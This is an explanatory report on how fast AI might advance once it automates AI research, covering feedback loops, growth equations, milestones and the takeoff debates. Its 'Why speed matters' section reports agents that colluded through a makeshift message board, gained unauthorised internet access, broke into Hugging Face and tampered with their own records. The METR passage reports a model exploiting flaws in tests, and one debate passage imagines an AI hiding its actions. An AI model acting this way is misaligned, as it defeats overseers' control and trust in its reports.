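# How fast AI could advance after human level, and the economics that drive it: how to judge the arguments

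## The feedback loop and the terms used to describe it

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical acceleration of progress in artificial intelligence (AI), in which years of advances arrive within months or less. It would be driven by a feedback loop in which AI systems help with the research that produces better AI systems, which then help more. AI companies already work this way to some extent, but researchers disagree sharply about what comes next. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) argue in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that preliminary evidence supports the possibility of an explosion and that governments should prepare for one. The philosopher Thorstad (2022) argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that the idea depends on scientifically implausible assumptions about growth.

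Recursive self-improvement, the loosest term, means AI systems helping to build more capable ones to any degree, so it covers a chatbot that fixes one bug in a training program. Self-sustaining acceleration requires progress to keep speeding up even if outside inputs such as people and chips stop growing. Takeoff is the period between AI that can do the work of human AI researchers and AI far better than any human at nearly every mental task. Authors use terms differently, so it helps to check their definitions. For example, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reserves "intelligence explosion" for capabilities that go to infinity in finite time, which the laws of physics presumably forbid.

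### What goes into a new model

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers that a training program adjusts until the model gives good answers. Building a better one takes researchers, data and computing power (called "compute").

AI companies use compute in three ways. They first use experiment compute to test ideas in trial runs. The ideas that survive go into the final training run, which can last three months or more. Inference compute then runs the finished model, either for paying customers or for the company's own research. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs took only about 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, and experiments took the other 90%. They cite another estimate that salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing a model. They found no public data on how much compute companies use to run AI as a researcher, although the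 size of the automated workforce depends on that amount.

Training data once consisted mostly of text from the internet and demonstrations by human experts. For mathematics and coding, companies now rely on attempts that the model generates and a program can check. AI research suits this method fairly well, since an AI system can change some code, run a test and see whether the result improved.

As an input to AI research, AI substitutes for researchers. A company can run as many copies of its model as its inference compute allows. Chan and colleagues calculate that if models reached expert level at AI research and cost about as much to run as today's models, one leading developer's present compute could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands that leading companies employ. This estimate depends heavily on those assumptions, and the millions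 would still have to share one stock of chips for their experiments.

### Good's argument and its missing premise

The classic version of the argument comes from the statistician Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. It runs as follows:

1. Call a machine ultraintelligent if it far surpasses every human at all intellectual activities.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
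3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than humans can, and those machines could design better ones again.
4. So an intelligence explosion follows, and human intelligence falls far behind.

I. J. Good thought that the intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but his argument leaves out a premise it needs: each improvement must increase the speed of research by a larger factor than the increase in research needed for the next improvement. Suppose one round of improvement doubles the research a company can do in a month. If the next round needs one and a half times as much research as the last, it takes three quarters as long, and progress speeds up. If it needs three times as much, it takes 50% longer, and progress slows down. In both cases the new machine is a better designer than its predecessor, so the first three steps of the argument hold either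 way.

Oddly, Good had put cost into the argument three years earlier. Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, imagined people teaching a machine its own construction and asking it to design "a far more economical and larger machine". (Good's guess for the date was 1978.)

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, reconstructed the argument premise by premise and found nearly the same weak point, which Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis: increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. The thesis could fail through diminishing returns, for example if a 10% gain in one generation yields 5% in the next, then 2.5%, and so on. In that case the machines level off about 21% above where they started. If the gain stays at 10%, they are a hundred times better after 49 generations. Chalmers regards disasters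 or a deliberate refusal to build such machines as more serious obstacles than diminishing returns, but that is a judgement about people and doesn't show which pattern AI research follows. Settling that requires measuring the resources each round of improvement takes and how much further research it makes possible.

### Three loops at three speeds

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, divide the feedback into three loops.

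In the software loop, AI finds better training algorithms, synthetic data and ways of using a finished model. Chan and colleagues point out that a company can put an improved system back to work on research almost at once. But if the improvement needs a new training run, that can add three months or more. An intelligence explosion that came from this loop alone, with the stock of chips fixed, would be called a software intelligence explosion.

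In the chip technology loop, AI does the research and design work of semiconductor companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. Each cycle takes years, because factories have to make the new chips before anyone can train a model on them.

The chip production loop increases the number of chips. At present, better models earn more revenue, which companies spend on chips to train and run still better models. Cunningham and colleagues consider it self-evident that this is already happening inside AI companies. This loop also takes years wherever it has to wait for new factories and data centres, though a company with cash can get existing chips sooner by outbidding others. Davidson and colleagues have a stronger version in mind, in which robots build the chip factories.

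Generation time, the time one trip around the feedback loop takes, matters as much as the gain per trip. A 10% gain every three months compounds to 46% a year, while the same gain every two years comes to less than 5% a year.

Davidson and colleagues estimate the chance that each loop would keep accelerating by itself at roughly 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. These estimates assume that AI has fully automated the work and that regulation and other human obstacles don't interfere. Software is the fastest loop, but they consider it the least likely to keep accelerating. They call their piece a rough research note, and the percentages should be treated as equally rough. The ordering is better supported, because twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, whereas it is disputed whether doubling all the research ever done on software would double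 how good the software is.

### Algorithmic efficiency, effective compute and elasticity

Algorithmic efficiency measures progress in software by the training compute it saves. If a model of a given ability took 300 units of compute to train last year and takes 100 this year, efficiency has tripled. Cunningham and colleagues report that the training needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, at predicting text fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5 each year.

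Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Suppose a company's methods become 3 times as efficient in a year, and it puts 4 times as much compute into its next training run. Its effective compute rises 12-fold, because with the old methods it would have needed 12 times the old compute to get the same model. If the supply of chips froze, only the 3-fold yearly gain from efficiency would remain, and a software intelligence explosion would have to start from that rate.

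Even the figure of 3 might be too high, because the multiplication treats software and chips as separate, and some software improvements save more compute in large training runs than in small ones. One estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite has efficiency growing by a factor of 2.5 a year at the largest scale and only 1.5 a year at small scale. Some apparent software progress may therefore result from bigger computers.

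An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity caused by a one percent change in another, with everything else fixed. If 10% more experiment compute speeds up algorithmic improvement by 4%, the elasticity is about 0.4. Elasticities multiply along a chain, which makes them useful for analyzing feedback loops. Suppose 1% more algorithmic efficiency makes models 0.5% more capable, and 1% more capability raises the rate of further improvement by 0.8%. The loop's strength is then 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. Cunningham and colleagues add the direct effect of past discoveries on new ones, which is small or negative where ideas get harder to find. Acceleration sustains itself only if the total exceeds 1.

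### Two measures of capability

The values 0.5 and 0.8 in that example depend on a way to measure how capable a model is. Capability has no natural unit, so researchers mostly use two proxies.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, publishes estimates of each model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in skilled human working time, that the model completes with a 50% success rate. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR times human experts on a set of mostly software tasks and fits a curve to each model's success rate. The tasks are tidier than real work, and a model with an eight-hour horizon can't necessarily do a professional's day of work. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed the data and found that the jump from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for models than the jump from 30 minutes to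 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

In 2026 the measure also had too few long tasks, and METR warned that readings above 16 hours were unreliable. Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) reports a horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% range from 5.3 to 66 hours. In June, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol raised a different problem because it often exploited flaws in the tests. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, its horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted those runs as failures, 71 if METR left them out and more than 270 if METR counted them as successes. METR endorsed none of these figures. In November, an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue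 on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but that models remained weaker at tasks that call for judgement than at coding.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, combines scores on many tests into one number. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives 166 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol. By November the newer GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 led the index. The combined number doesn't show how a model's ability varies by field. GPT-6 Astra was ahead in mathematics but scored 164 to Fable 5.1's 167 in software engineering. A high score also does not guarantee good performance on ordinary work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested those two models and four others on real tasks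 from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

### How far AI had taken over AI research by December 2026

By late 2026 AI wrote most of the code at the leading companies, and Anthropic reported that in August AI completed 26% of its research and development work with only high-level supervision. But AI could not yet replace the researchers. METR (2026) thought it unlikely that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research, and when METR had models design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR nevertheless concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably accounted for most of the speedup. Outsiders can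 check little of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the most informative evidence from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Progress can also double in speed even if the feedback loop is too weak to sustain itself. In a rough calculation from September, Cunningham and colleagues found that each extra point on the Epoch index would have to raise research productivity by at least 15% for the acceleration to sustain itself. They estimated that the actual figure since the launch of coding agents was about 9% and rising.

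### Steps for testing a claim about speed

Take the claim that automated research would deliver ten years of progress in one. A reader can test it in this order:

1. Fix the milestones: where the ten years start, where they end, and what counts as progress.
2. Choose an equation for growth, and see what it implies before any data go in.
3. Estimate the returns to research, meaning how much efficiency each doubling of total research effort buys.
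4. Look for bottlenecks in experiments, in tasks that only humans can do and in the length of training runs.
5. Measure how much AI already speeds up AI research.
6. Put the pieces into a complete model of takeoff and vary the assumptions.
7. Check whether the chips and electricity could exist by the date in question.
8. Ask whether revenue and investors could pay for them.
9. Work out what the claim implies for the wider economy.
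10. Compare the answer with the forecasts of experts, professional forecasters and financial markets.

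## Fixing the milestones and the measure of speed

The claim that takeoff will be fast can be tested only if it specifies two milestones and a way to measure the speed between them. Two people could predict the same events and still disagree about whether takeoff would be fast. One might start counting when AI can do a company's coding and the other when it can do all the research, or one might measure calendar time and the other economic growth.

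In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Williams (2026) separates three claims that people often hold together: AI will soon speed up its own progress, this will quickly produce superintelligence, and superintelligence will transform the world very shortly afterwards. Each claim is about the speed of a different step, so someone could accept the first two and still think the transformation would take decades.

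### The expected sequence of milestones

The most detailed definitions come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. It expects AI to take over coding first, then AI research as a whole, and then to pass humans at nearly everything.

In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) define an automated coder as AI so useful for programming that the leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. This test compares a company without engineers to one without AI, so AI could pass while still failing at some jobs. No company is likely to face that choice, so the evidence has to be indirect. The group used to rely on METR's time horizons, but it is unclear which horizon would correspond to an automated coder, or whether any finite one would. According to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D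 automation in ~2032* (2026), one assumption about how the horizon grows could move the group's predicted date from 2028 to 2049.

Lifland and colleagues now prefer to track coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. They subtract 1 from it, because an uplift of 1 means no help. If engineers go from 1.5 times their normal speed to 2 times, the help they get from AI has doubled. They estimate how long such a doubling takes and extrapolate to the uplift they would expect from an automated coder.

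A superhuman AI researcher must also have research taste, which *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) defines as skill at setting research directions, choosing experiments and learning from them. AI passes the version of the test in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) if a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. One could check this by giving an all-AI team and an all-human team the same problems and compute, then asking experts to judge the results without knowing which team produced them.

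Older forecasts used a stricter test for a "superhuman AI researcher". *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) required an AI that could do the best human researcher's job 30 times faster, and a company had to be able to run 30 times as many copies as it had human researchers, using 5% of its compute. The term therefore meant something harder to achieve in early 2025 than it did in late 2026. *Takeoff Forecast* also gave a 15% chance that the first AI to master coding would already be a superhuman researcher, because people are bad at predicting which skills will be hard.

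Superintelligence is harder to recognise. In the AI Futures model, its lead over the best humans must be twice their lead over the median professional, on nearly every mental task. Kokotajlo and Lifland apply a similar rule to AI researchers, measuring the lead in doublings. If the best researcher's work is worth eight times the median researcher's, a lead of three doublings, then a superintelligent AI researcher would be six doublings above the best human, or 64 times as good. It is hard to see what exam could show that. An earlier milestone, AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, is easier to check because experts in each field could compare its work with their own.

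Wide effects on industry have no standard definition. The slides *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* distinguish how fast AI improves from how fast its impact on the world grows. Davidson's model, as Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* describes it, measures the time from when AI can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to when it can do 100%. Both thresholds measure AI's ability rather than its actual effects. A test of those effects might be world output growing by 30% a year, about ten times today's rate, which economic statistics would show after a delay.

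### Three measures of speed

The simplest measure is the time between two milestones. AI Impacts, a research group, cites Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, which defines a slow takeoff as lasting decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Forecasters in 2026 often call anything under a year fast, which would usually be moderate by Bostrom's definition. They also choose different starting milestones. Kokotajlo and Lifland start from the superhuman coder, while METR's note starts from the superhuman AI researcher.

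Another option is to compare the pace of AI progress with a baseline. Kokotajlo and Lifland ask how many weeks of work without AI would yield as much algorithmic progress as one week with it. That number is the multiplier, and they guessed 5 for a superhuman coder, 25 for a superhuman AI researcher, 250 for a superintelligent one and 2,000 for general superintelligence. At 25, a year's worth of progress takes about two weeks, and at 2,000 it takes a little over four hours. They say the forecast relies substantially on intuition.

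The baseline for a measure of AI progress matters as much as the multiplier. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much to research, provided AI is plausibly the cause. In November 2026 Anthropic said that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) interprets METR's evidence as showing that the company had already crossed it. If Anthropic is progressing at twice its historical rate, "ten times the historical pace" means five times today's pace. A multiplier for overall progress also differs from one for staff productivity. Lifland and colleagues put the AI-driven speedup of overall progress at 1.7 times, and they stress that this is a much bigger effect than making employees 1.7 times as productive.

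Economic growth is a third measure. In *Takeoff speeds*, the AI safety researcher Christiano (2018) proposed calling takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Output doubles in four years if it grows about 19% a year, and in about 23 years if it grows 3% a year.

AI Impacts checked the historical record for similar jumps, in which output doubled in some number of years without first having doubled over a period four times as long. It found them only before 3000 BC, and estimates of output in prehistory are very rough. Even the Industrial Revolution was gradual by this standard.

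"Slow" is a confusing name for what Christiano had in mind, which was closer to "gradual". *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* points out that a smooth takeoff could take less calendar time than a sudden one. Astral Codex Ten compares gradual but rapid progress to skiing down Mount Everest, where no point on the slope is much lower than the point a millimetre away, but the skier still descends very fast.

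### One path on all three measures

Suppose the automated coder arrives in January 2028, the superhuman AI researcher in January 2029 and superintelligence in July 2030. During the 18 months between the last two milestones, AI progresses at ten times today's pace. World output grows by 3% a year through 2031, then by 20% a year from 2032 to 2035, and first doubles within a single year in 2037.

| Measure | Result on this path | Verdict |
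|---|---|---|
| Time from automated coder to superintelligence | 30 months | Slow if the limit is one year, fast if it is three |
| Time from superhuman AI researcher to superintelligence | 18 months | Moderate on Bostrom's scale |
| Pace of AI progress | 15 years of progress at today's pace in 18 months | Fast, and an intelligence explosion |
| World output | Doubles over 2032–2035, before it doubles in one year | Slow by Christiano's test |

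Christiano's test can give a different result even if the AI is the same. Suppose regulation and a shortage of factories hold growth at 3% through 2034, and output then doubles in 2035. The takeoff now counts as fast because the economy responded more slowly.

### What Yudkowsky, Hanson and Christiano disagreed about

Part of the older dispute over takeoff was about such measures, but the participants also disagreed about how AI would advance. *The Hanson–Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* collects blog posts in which Robin Hanson, Eliezer Yudkowsky and colleagues argued about whether one project could suddenly leave everyone else behind. Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, thought it could, while Hanson, an economist, expected many competing projects and gradual gains.

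On the blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson found it plausible that machines would eventually beat people at almost every mental task, but found a "local explosion" hard to accept. In the typical version of that scenario, which Muehlhauser (2016) quotes in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, one AI system and a small team start with resources that are tiny on a global scale, find a big innovation in software architecture, and race ahead. Hanson defines intelligence as average ability across many mental tasks, so by that definition the project would have to improve at a great many tasks at once.

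The leading AI companies of 2026 are very different from that small team. Chan and colleagues report that these companies are spending more, as a share of US GDP, than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo Program combined. Still, one of them could pull far ahead of its rivals if it automated research first.

Christiano's 2018 essay shifted attention to the period before very powerful AI exists. He argued that a worse version of something is easier to build, and that a somewhat worse version of powerful AI would have almost as much impact. Weaker systems should therefore transform the world before very powerful AI arrives. Christiano thought the history of technology supported this, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception.

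In a 2021 exchange with Christiano about the second step, Yudkowsky replied that a system with 95% of the technology may have far less than 95% of the impact. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, added only a little to earlier AI technology but broke the trend in playing strength. Some abilities are useful only when complete. For example, an AI that can hide 95% of what it does will wait to act until it can hide everything. Yudkowsky also expected regulation and slow institutions to keep weaker AI from affecting the economy much. Designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day changes little if approval and manufacturing take months. He therefore predicted that economic output would stay on trend until AI abruptly destroyed the world.

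Christiano and Yudkowsky both used the comparison between chimpanzees and humans, which have similar brains even though only humans build nuclear plants. Christiano explained the difference by saying that evolution never selected chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas companies build AI to be useful at every stage. Yudkowsky answered that evolution didn't select humans for nuclear engineering either. He argued that a small change to an ape's brain had brought a huge range of new abilities, so a small change to an AI system might do the same.

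The remaining possibility is a single decisive discovery, which Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky later discussed with several others. The researcher Carl Shulman argued that technological progress, including in computer science, has come from so many separate ideas that it averages out into fairly smooth trends. He said a "secret sauce" algorithm with no weaker predecessors would be a "separate, additional miracle" that happened to arrive just as the feedback loop was taking off. But Shulman did expect the loop itself to accelerate progress wildly, so someone can doubt that there will be a single decisive discovery and still expect a fast takeoff.

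Rob Bensinger, another participant, objected that whether such an algorithm exists is a fact about computation, and that trends in ship sizes or bridge lengths are little evidence about it. Yudkowsky gave the example of the Wright brothers' aeroplane, which flew when earlier machines had not. Ajeya Cotra replied that the first flight had little immediate effect on travel. Aircraft became important only after decades of investment, and quantities that many people work hard to improve, such as the cost per mile, tend to change more smoothly. On this view, AI had already reached its equivalent of the first flight, perhaps with AlexNet, an image-recognition system from 2012.

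By late 2026 the evidence favoured Christiano and Shulman on how AI improves. Several companies built many weaker versions first, and Chan and colleagues describe progress over the last few years as rapid but largely steady. Yudkowsky's prediction that output would stay on trend has also held so far. None of this settles what happens after AI automates research. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Christiano now expects very rapid progress soon.

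### Automation, acceleration and singularity

Cunningham and colleagues warn against confusing self-sustaining acceleration with automatable research or with a mathematical singularity, in which capability becomes infinite in finite time. AI research is automatable when AI can make improvements at least as good as human researchers can for the same cost, even if companies still employ people.

To see the difference, suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Successive doublings of algorithmic efficiency could follow any of these patterns:

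- They take 6, 9 and 13.5 months. Research is fully automated, but progress slows down.
- They take 12, 9, 7.5 and 6.75 months, and get ever closer to 6. Progress keeps speeding up, but efficiency never becomes infinite.
- They take 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, and so on. The total never exceeds 24 months, so on paper efficiency becomes infinite within two years.

Acceleration can also start before full automation, if AI helps a fixed number of human researchers enough. Cunningham and colleagues expect the strength of the feedback loop to change over time, so the acceleration might last only a few rounds. Efficiency might also keep accelerating while capability levels off, or AI might get much better at improving algorithms without getting much better at other work.

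The computer scientist Narayanan draws similar distinctions at an earlier stage, in response to a chart of how much research Anthropic had automated. Handing tasks to AI differs from automating the whole process, and neither guarantees faster progress. Many software teams now have AI write nearly all their code, yet they release software only moderately faster. Narayanan expects people to keep doing the hard-to-specify work between tasks, which would limit the speed of the whole process, though better AI systems could prove this forecast wrong.

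### Why speed matters

Chan and colleagues worry most about AI advancing faster than society can respond. AI might speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each recipient. In cybersecurity, attack and defence are both mostly digital, so defenders have a better chance of keeping up.

Speed could also weaken human oversight. As people do less of the research, they may lose the chance to notice problems and the expertise to fix them. Chan and colleagues cite an incident in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents, assigned to work separately on security tests, coordinated through a makeshift message board. The agents gained unauthorised internet access, broke into the AI company Hugging Face and tried to tamper with their own records.

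A faster pace also makes any lead larger. If AI advanced ten times faster than it does today, a company or country three months behind its rival would be missing 30 months of progress at today's pace. Chan and colleagues fear that a state could turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one, and that rivals might strike first to prevent it. They acknowledge that physical experiments, supply chains and regulation could slow the effects of even superhuman AI, and that AI could also speed up work on safety.

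In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, the economics writer Smith (2026) has come to doubt that the intelligence explosion is the right thing to argue about. Smith complains that almost every discussion of AI safety centres on whether self-improvement is near and whether to slow AI down to prevent an explosion. In another essay on the blog Noahpinion, Smith treats the explosion as already under way and observes that people still live basically the same lives and that productivity growth is decent but unremarkable.

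Smith is right that an explosion in AI capability need not transform daily life. Gradual progress would not make AI safe either, because a system that can help design a virus is dangerous however slowly companies developed it. But speed determines how much time there is to prepare. A country that needs two years to build up its vaccine production would have time to do so if that system arrived in five years, but not if it arrived in six months.

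## Choosing a growth equation and seeing what it implies

The next step is to choose an equation that links the speed of AI progress to the amount of research behind it. Most models of a software intelligence explosion use one from the economist Charles Jones, who wanted to explain growth in ordinary economies. The choice needs care because some of the most dramatic results come from the equation's mathematical form, and better data would not change them.

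### Jones's equation for ideas

In the early 1990s many growth models implied that an economy with more researchers would grow permanently faster. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, showed that the records of industrialised countries didn't fit this, and proposed a modified model. In the notation that AI researchers now use, its central equation is

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta L^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta}$$

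Here $A$ is the stock of ideas, which for AI usually means algorithmic efficiency, and $dA/dt$ is how fast it rises. $L$ is the amount of research labour, and $\delta$ is a constant for how productive each researcher is.

The exponent $\lambda$ (lambda) measures how much progress increases when more people work at the same time. At $\lambda = 1$, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress. At $\lambda = 0.5$, they make only 1.4 times as much, because they duplicate each other's work.

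The exponent $\beta$ (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by $A$ gives the percentage growth rate, $\delta L^{\lambda} A^{-\beta}$. If $\beta$ is 0, a team of fixed size keeps efficiency growing at a constant percentage rate. If $\beta$ is 1, the same team's percentage growth rate halves each time efficiency doubles.

For example, Jones (2021) notes in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* that the number of transistors on a computer chip grew by a steady 35% a year for decades, but that by the end of that period each doubling took 18 times as much research effort as in the early 1970s. With $\lambda$ set at 1, this implies a $\beta$ of about 0.2.

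If research labour grows at a steady rate, $A$ eventually grows $\lambda/\beta$ times as fast. This ratio is $r$, the returns to research. With an $r$ of 2, a research workforce that grows 5% a year sustains 10% yearly growth in efficiency. Cumulative research effort also ends up growing 5% a year, so efficiency doubles twice each time cumulative effort doubles.

### Putting AI in the researchers' place

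In Jones's model the number of researchers ultimately depends on population, and better ideas don't directly produce more people. Automated research is different. On a fixed stock of chips, an AI system that needs half as much compute can run as twice as many copies. Labour is then proportional to efficiency, $L = kA$, and substituting this into Jones's equation gives

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = cA^{1+\lambda-\beta}$$

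where $c$ gathers up the constants. The percentage growth rate is now $cA^{\lambda-\beta}$. It rises as $A$ rises if $\lambda$ is larger than $\beta$, which is the same as $r$ being above 1. Put another way, a 1% gain in efficiency adds 1% to the workforce, and a workforce 1% larger can sustain efficiency $r$% higher. Above 1, each trip round the loop returns more than went in.

The weakest step is $L = kA$. It fits well if $A$ measures inference efficiency, meaning how little compute a trained model needs to run. Chan and colleagues also apply it to training efficiency, which produces better researchers rather than more of them. This requires assuming that the effective workforce grows in proportion to the gain in capability, which they call potentially questionable. The existing estimates of $r$ for AI all use training efficiency, so they don't quite match the case where the theory works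 best.

The mismatch could lead the model to understate the strength of the loop as well as overstate it. Chan and colleagues point out that a crowd of mediocre researchers might never replace one genius, in which case gains in capability would count for more than the model allows. The Oxford researcher Toby Ord says that a model in which AI only gets cheaper to run describes a "labour explosion", not an intelligence explosion. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), he treats such a model as something of a lower bound, because the automated researchers could also work on making AI smarter.

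### Ten times the pace in a year and a half

Chan and colleagues put numbers into the equation. They average estimates from three areas of AI research, which gives $\lambda = 1.40$ and $\beta = 1.01$, so $r$ is about 1.39. The calculation then runs as follows:

1. The difference $\lambda - \beta$ is 0.39, so each doubling of efficiency multiplies the growth rate by $2^{0.39}$, or about 1.31.
2. Each doubling therefore takes 1/1.31, or about 76%, as long as the one before.
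3. For the growth rate to rise tenfold, efficiency must double $\log_2(10)/0.39$ times, which is about 8.5.
4. At the recent pace of software progress, the first doubling takes 4.5 months. The next ones take 3.4, 2.6 and 2.0 months, and so on.
5. Nine doublings, rounding up to keep the sum simple, take about 17 months.

By then a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

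The 17-month total is proportional to the length of the first doubling. The estimate that the training needed to match GPT-2 fell 2.5-fold each year implies a doubling time of about nine months, which would raise the total to nearly three years. The first doubling could also be much shorter than 4.5 months, because full automation would add a huge amount of research labour at once. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives a rough estimate of one or two months, which would cut the total to between four and eight months.

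The $\lambda$ of 1.40 is oddly high. Ord treats 1 as the maximum, since $\lambda$ is supposed to represent researchers getting in each other's way. At 1.40, doubling the number of researchers would multiply progress by 2.6. Jones allows any positive value, and a high one might be plausible for a machine. In an afterthought to *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff argued that the parts of one large machine could share their work in far more detail than human scientists can by talking. But the 1.40 comes from data on human authors, who lack this advantage.

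An estimate of $\beta$ depends on the $\lambda$ used with it, so it would be wrong to lower $\lambda$ to 1 and leave $\beta$ unchanged. A fairer check keeps $r$ at 1.39, so setting $\lambda$ to 1 makes $\beta$ 0.72. Each doubling then takes 82% as long as the last, and the tenfold speedup takes about 23 months. So $r$ determines whether progress speeds up, but how quickly it speeds up also depends on $\lambda$.

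### The same calculation with r just below 1

If $r$ is instead 0.9 and $\lambda$ is still 1.40, then $\beta$ is about 1.56, and each doubling takes 11% longer than the one before.

| | r = 1.39 | r = 1 | r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | 4.5 months |
| Third doubling | 2.6 months | 4.5 months | 5.6 months |
| Sixth doubling | 1.2 months | 4.5 months | 7.7 months |
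| Ninth doubling | 0.5 months | 4.5 months | 10.7 months |
| Time for all nine | 17 months | 40 months | 65 months |

Growth slows gradually in the last column. The growth rate takes more than three years to halve, and by then efficiency is over 80 times its starting level.

An $r$ below 1 means that progress slows down over time rather than speeding up, but the first year can still be alarmingly fast if automation starts the process at a high speed. Forethought works through a case with an $r$ of 0.7 in which the first doubling takes one month. The next four take longer, at 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, but software still improves about 30-fold in under a year. Forethought compares this very roughly with the yearly improvement in leading AI systems in early 2025, which included the gains from more and better chips.

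### Where the infinity comes from

In Chan and colleagues' example, each doubling of efficiency takes a fixed fraction of the time the previous one took, so infinitely many doublings would take only 19 months. Mathematically, efficiency becomes infinite two months after the pace of progress reaches ten times today's.

Chan and colleagues say the equation breaks down before that point, because some problems must be solved in sequence and hardware speed is limited. But within the equation, lasting acceleration always leads to infinity. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) considers two definitions of a software intelligence explosion, a sustained rise in the growth rate and a singularity, and finds that in its model exactly the same conditions produce both.

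Ord's challenge is that this link comes partly from the choice of equation. The usual models have the form

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = kA^{p}$$

Ord calls this exponent $r$, but I call it $p$ here to distinguish it from the returns to research, $r$. In the model above, $p = 1 + \lambda - \beta$. The two are easy to confuse because both equal 1.39 with Chan and colleagues' numbers. They cross 1 at the same point but can differ elsewhere. For example, with a $\lambda$ of 1 and the $\beta$ of 0.2 for chips, $r$ is 5 and $p$ is 1.8.

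When $p$ is 1, growth is exponential. For any value above 1, $A$ follows a hyperbola, a curve that reaches infinity at a fixed date. *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, by the roboticist Hans Moravec (2003), shows how sensitive that date is to $p$. If $A$ starts at 1 and $k$ is 1, the singularity comes at time 1 when $p$ is 2, and at time 100 when $p$ is 1.01.

Growth can be faster than exponential without any such date. Ord's example, which Moravec also had in a slightly different form, is

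$$\frac{dA}{dt} = A\log(A)$$

The percentage growth rate here is $\log(A)$, which rises by the same amount every time $A$ doubles. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the next ones take very roughly a half, a third and a quarter of that. The sum of 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 and so on has no limit, so $A$ stays finite on every date, even though it accelerates forever as an exponential of an exponential. In the power-law model, each doubling multiplies the growth rate by a fixed factor instead of adding a fixed amount.

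On that rough series, the first nine doublings take about 13 months, compared with 17 in Chan and colleagues' example. The path without a singularity is faster throughout the period anyone could realistically see. Whether an equation contains a singularity is therefore a poor guide to how dangerous the next two years would be.

Ord's general test adds up the time needed for each small step. When $A$ grows at rate $f(A)$, a small step $dA$ takes $dA/f(A)$, so the time to reach infinity is

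$$t^{*} = \int_{A_0}^{\infty}\frac{dA}{f(A)}$$

There is a singularity if this total is finite (and $f(A)$ stays positive). Squaring the logarithm in $A\log(A)$ is enough to make the total finite.

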